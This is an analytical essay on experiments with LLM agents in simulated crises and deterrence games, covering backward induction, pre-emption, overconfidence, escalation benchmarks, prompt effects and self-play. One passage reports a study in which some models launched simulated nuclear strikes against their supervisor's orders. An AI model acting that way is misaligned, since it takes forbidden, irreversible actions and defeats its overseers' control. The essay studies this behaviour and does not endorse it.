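Sonnet kept the peace in every baseline game, but never when the agents knew which period would be the last. The agents often justified attacking by backward induction. By this reasoning, both sides should attack in the tenth and last period because there is no later peace to preserve. Since both will attack in the tenth period regardless, they gain nothing by waiting in the ninth and should attack then too, and so on back to the first.

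This argument may not be correct for Chupilkin's game. The prompt ranked the outcomes but didn't specify whether the agents collect a payoff in every period or only once, when the game ends. If they collect only once, the argument is correct. But if they collect in every period and the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, then agents that both hold back in the ninth period and attack in the tenth each get 3 + 2 = 5. An agent that attacks in the ninth gets at most 4, because the attack ends the game. Each should therefore hold back in the ninth period if it expects the other to. Gemini nevertheless concluded that immediate attack was the only strategy consistent with backward induction. It may have been repeating the textbook answer to a slightly different game, as Teo suspected models sometimes do.

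The timing of the attacks weakly supports this suspicion. In 60 of the 80 games with a known end, war came in the first period. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) used ten-round games that continued after a betrayal, and the older models tested moved towards betrayal as the end approached. If those models had followed backward induction, they would have betrayed each other from the start.

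### Attacking before the other side does

Chupilkin's game tests pre-emption, or attacking for fear that the other side will attack first. GPT-5 reasoned this way in the baseline version, writing that an attack would guarantee it avoided the worst outcome. The game can't show whether the prospect of retaliation restrains a model, because the victim of an attack can't hit back.

Rousseau's hunters had a similar fear, but they all preferred the stag, whereas Chupilkin's agents did best by attacking a peaceful opponent. The agents were greedy in the sense used in the earlier arms-building example, so temptation rather than fear may have caused some of the wars. Agents that wanted only security might have attacked less. The wars also don't look like spirals, because 51 of the 52 wars in the baseline version began in the first period, before either side had done anything.

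Chupilkin credits the messages with helping the agents build trust. One GPT-5 agent ingeniously proposed that either side should announce an attack a period in advance, so that neither had to fear surprise. But by Chupilkin's description, agents could not read each other's messages until the second period, and nearly all of the reduction in war had appeared by then. War came in the first period in 51 of the 80 baseline games and in 33 of the 80 games with messages. The models must have responded to the prospect of talking, or just to the different wording of their instructions.

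This makes the result hard to use in the argument over reassurance. Kydd's theory implies that a promise should do little to reassure a suspicious rival if making it risks nothing. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because most of the agents chose before the promises arrived.

### Two sides that both expect to win

To support their case, critics of rational deterrence theory need evidence of errors that systematically make war more likely. Payne's "optimism" figures of 135 points for GPT-5.2, 172 for Claude and 179 for Gemini don't establish such a bias, because they average only the turns on which a model underestimated how far its opponent would escalate. A forecaster that guessed 100 points too low half the time and 100 points too high the other half would score 100 on this measure despite having no bias.

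Averaged over all forecasts, GPT-5.2 guessed 43 points too low, Claude 6 points too high and Gemini 55 points too high. Payne calls GPT-5.2's forecasts wishful thinking, but the model may have expected its opponents to be as restrained as it was, which would be an unmotivated error like those Jervis described. Applying Kaufmann's test would require turns on which GPT-5.2's expectations differed from the outcome that would have benefited it.

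Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, found that models' errors leaned towards overconfidence. They held 60 debates between different models and asked each debater privately, after each of its three speeches, how likely it was to win. The average estimate was 73 per cent after the opening speech and 83 per cent after the last. In 61.7 per cent of the debates, both sides' final estimates were 75 per cent or more.

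In Fearon's model, that much mutual optimism leaves no bargaining range unless war is very costly. If A and B each put their own chance of winning at 0.75, then B puts A's chance at 0.25, which is 0.5 below A's own estimate. They will fight unless their combined costs of war would be at least half the value of what they are disputing.

Private information can't easily explain this optimism, because each debater had read everything except its opponent's latest speech. The increase is also hard to defend as rational, because new information should encourage some debaters and discourage others, leaving average confidence about where it started. Instead, average confidence rose by 10 points after the debaters had seen the case against them. It rose by 11 points when models debated copies of themselves, and by 7 when Prasad and Nguyen told them beforehand that their chance of winning was exactly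 50 per cent.

The debating models' overconfidence supports the critics more than anything in Payne's games does, but a debate differs from a crisis. The debaters had nothing to lose by overstating their chances, and nobody offered them a settlement. A model that puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent might still settle for half the prize. Success in a debate also depends on the judges, and the AI judges that Prasad and Nguyen tried often disagreed with one another. A model might be more realistic about troops and aircraft, which it can count. College debaters in an earlier study put their chances at 65 per cent on average, so people share the bias to some extent.

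The bias was also fairly easy to reduce. When models were told that the odds were even, no debate ended with both sides more than 75 per cent confident of winning. Asking debaters to consider why their opponent might win cut the rise in confidence to three percentage points. The second remedy is more useful to a government because nobody can tell it the true odds of a war.

Models also make ordinary bargaining errors. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had models haggle over the price of an object and found that the opening offer strongly predicted the final price, with a correlation of about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A seller's first price can reveal something about its costs, so some correlation is reasonable, but sellers with quite different costs often opened at 50, so the offer carried little information. If models bargained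 over territory in the same way, the side that made the first demand could gain more than its strength justified, and the other side's government might then refuse to honour the deal.

### Asking the same question again

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested how stable such choices are. They asked eight models what a named country should do in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crisis escalation. They asked each question five times, with the options in random order. With variations, this produced about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

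A model's five answers all agreed on only 43 per cent of these questions overall, with rates ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Almost all of the nuclear recommendations were for threats. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, whereas nuclear strikes were common in Payne's games, where escalation won territory.

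Rational deterrence theory allows for some inconsistency. As in Signorino and Tarar's version, a stronger threat would make an inconsistent model less likely to attack without ruling an attack out. In practice, though, a defender can't learn what such a model will do by testing it once. Human advisers might be inconsistent too, but Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

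The study also offers a limited test of need. In some versions of each question, Jensen and colleagues added that the country's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This significantly raised the share of nuclear answers for three of the eight models, by between 4 and 8 percentage points, including 4.2 points for GPT-5.2. Because the effect on GPT-5.2 was so small, the deadline or the rewards for escalation probably did more than alarming language to transform its behavior in Payne's deadline games. This comparison is only suggestive, though, because a single multiple-choice question is very different from a long game.

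Changing which country the models advised had a larger effect. In otherwise identical scenarios, they chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference may reflect sensible reasoning about the countries' different military doctrines, or repetition of what people commonly write about them. An adversary trying to predict the models' advice would need to know which explanation is correct.

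### How far prompts can change the result

Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' war game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They first varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. The scoring scale may partly explain the drop. It ran from −2 for the most peaceful actions to 60 for a nuclear attack, so a few random choices could raise the average far more than they could lower it.

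Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation to the instructions lowered the score by only 8 per cent. Instructing the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting lowered it by 57 per cent. Nuclear attacks, already rare, disappeared.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models are premature. Their results come from one small model and ten runs of each version, and they measured escalation but not whether the countries achieved their aims. A defender that always de-escalates may invite attack, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games without deadlines. Changing a model's instructions so that it escalates less also changes the credibility of the government's threats.

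Models don't always follow instructions, either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 12 models in which some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Changes that should be irrelevant can also affect their choices. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a one-round nuclear game in which, Jensen and colleagues report, some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. A rational agent's choice would not depend on the language, unless the agent took it as a clue to which country it was advising.

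### Agents trained against each other

None of these models was trained by playing through thousands of simulated crises, so experiments with them are a poor test of whether training by optimisation produces rational deterrers. A better test would use self-play, in which agents improve by playing against each other or copies of themselves. Self-play studies of deterrence are hard to find, but studies of other games suggest what might go wrong.

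*Energy as a Concealable State in Adversarial UAV Patrolling* (2026) describes a patrolling drone that must sometimes recharge and an attacker choosing when to strike. When the two learned independently, each kept adapting to the other's latest strategy, and their strategies cycled. The researchers therefore switched to a method that averages each agent's past strategies. Training agents on deterrence could produce a similar cycle. Once challengers learn never to attack a firm defender, training no longer rewards the defender for staying firm. The defender may then drift towards giving way until a challenger discovers that attacking works again.

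*When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that agents trained by self-play, mostly on simple poker games, did badly when an adversary removed some of their options at important moments. Further training did not restore their performance. Rivals in a crisis often try to remove each other's options, such as by blocking a line of retreat, so an agent that plays well with its usual options might choose poorly among those left.

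Nobody appears to have repeated the crisis experiments on the models released in late 2026. Jensen and colleagues' study tested the newest models so far, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A repeat of Payne's games would be more informative if each scenario were run with and without a deadline, and if the winner of a nuclear war also suffered losses.
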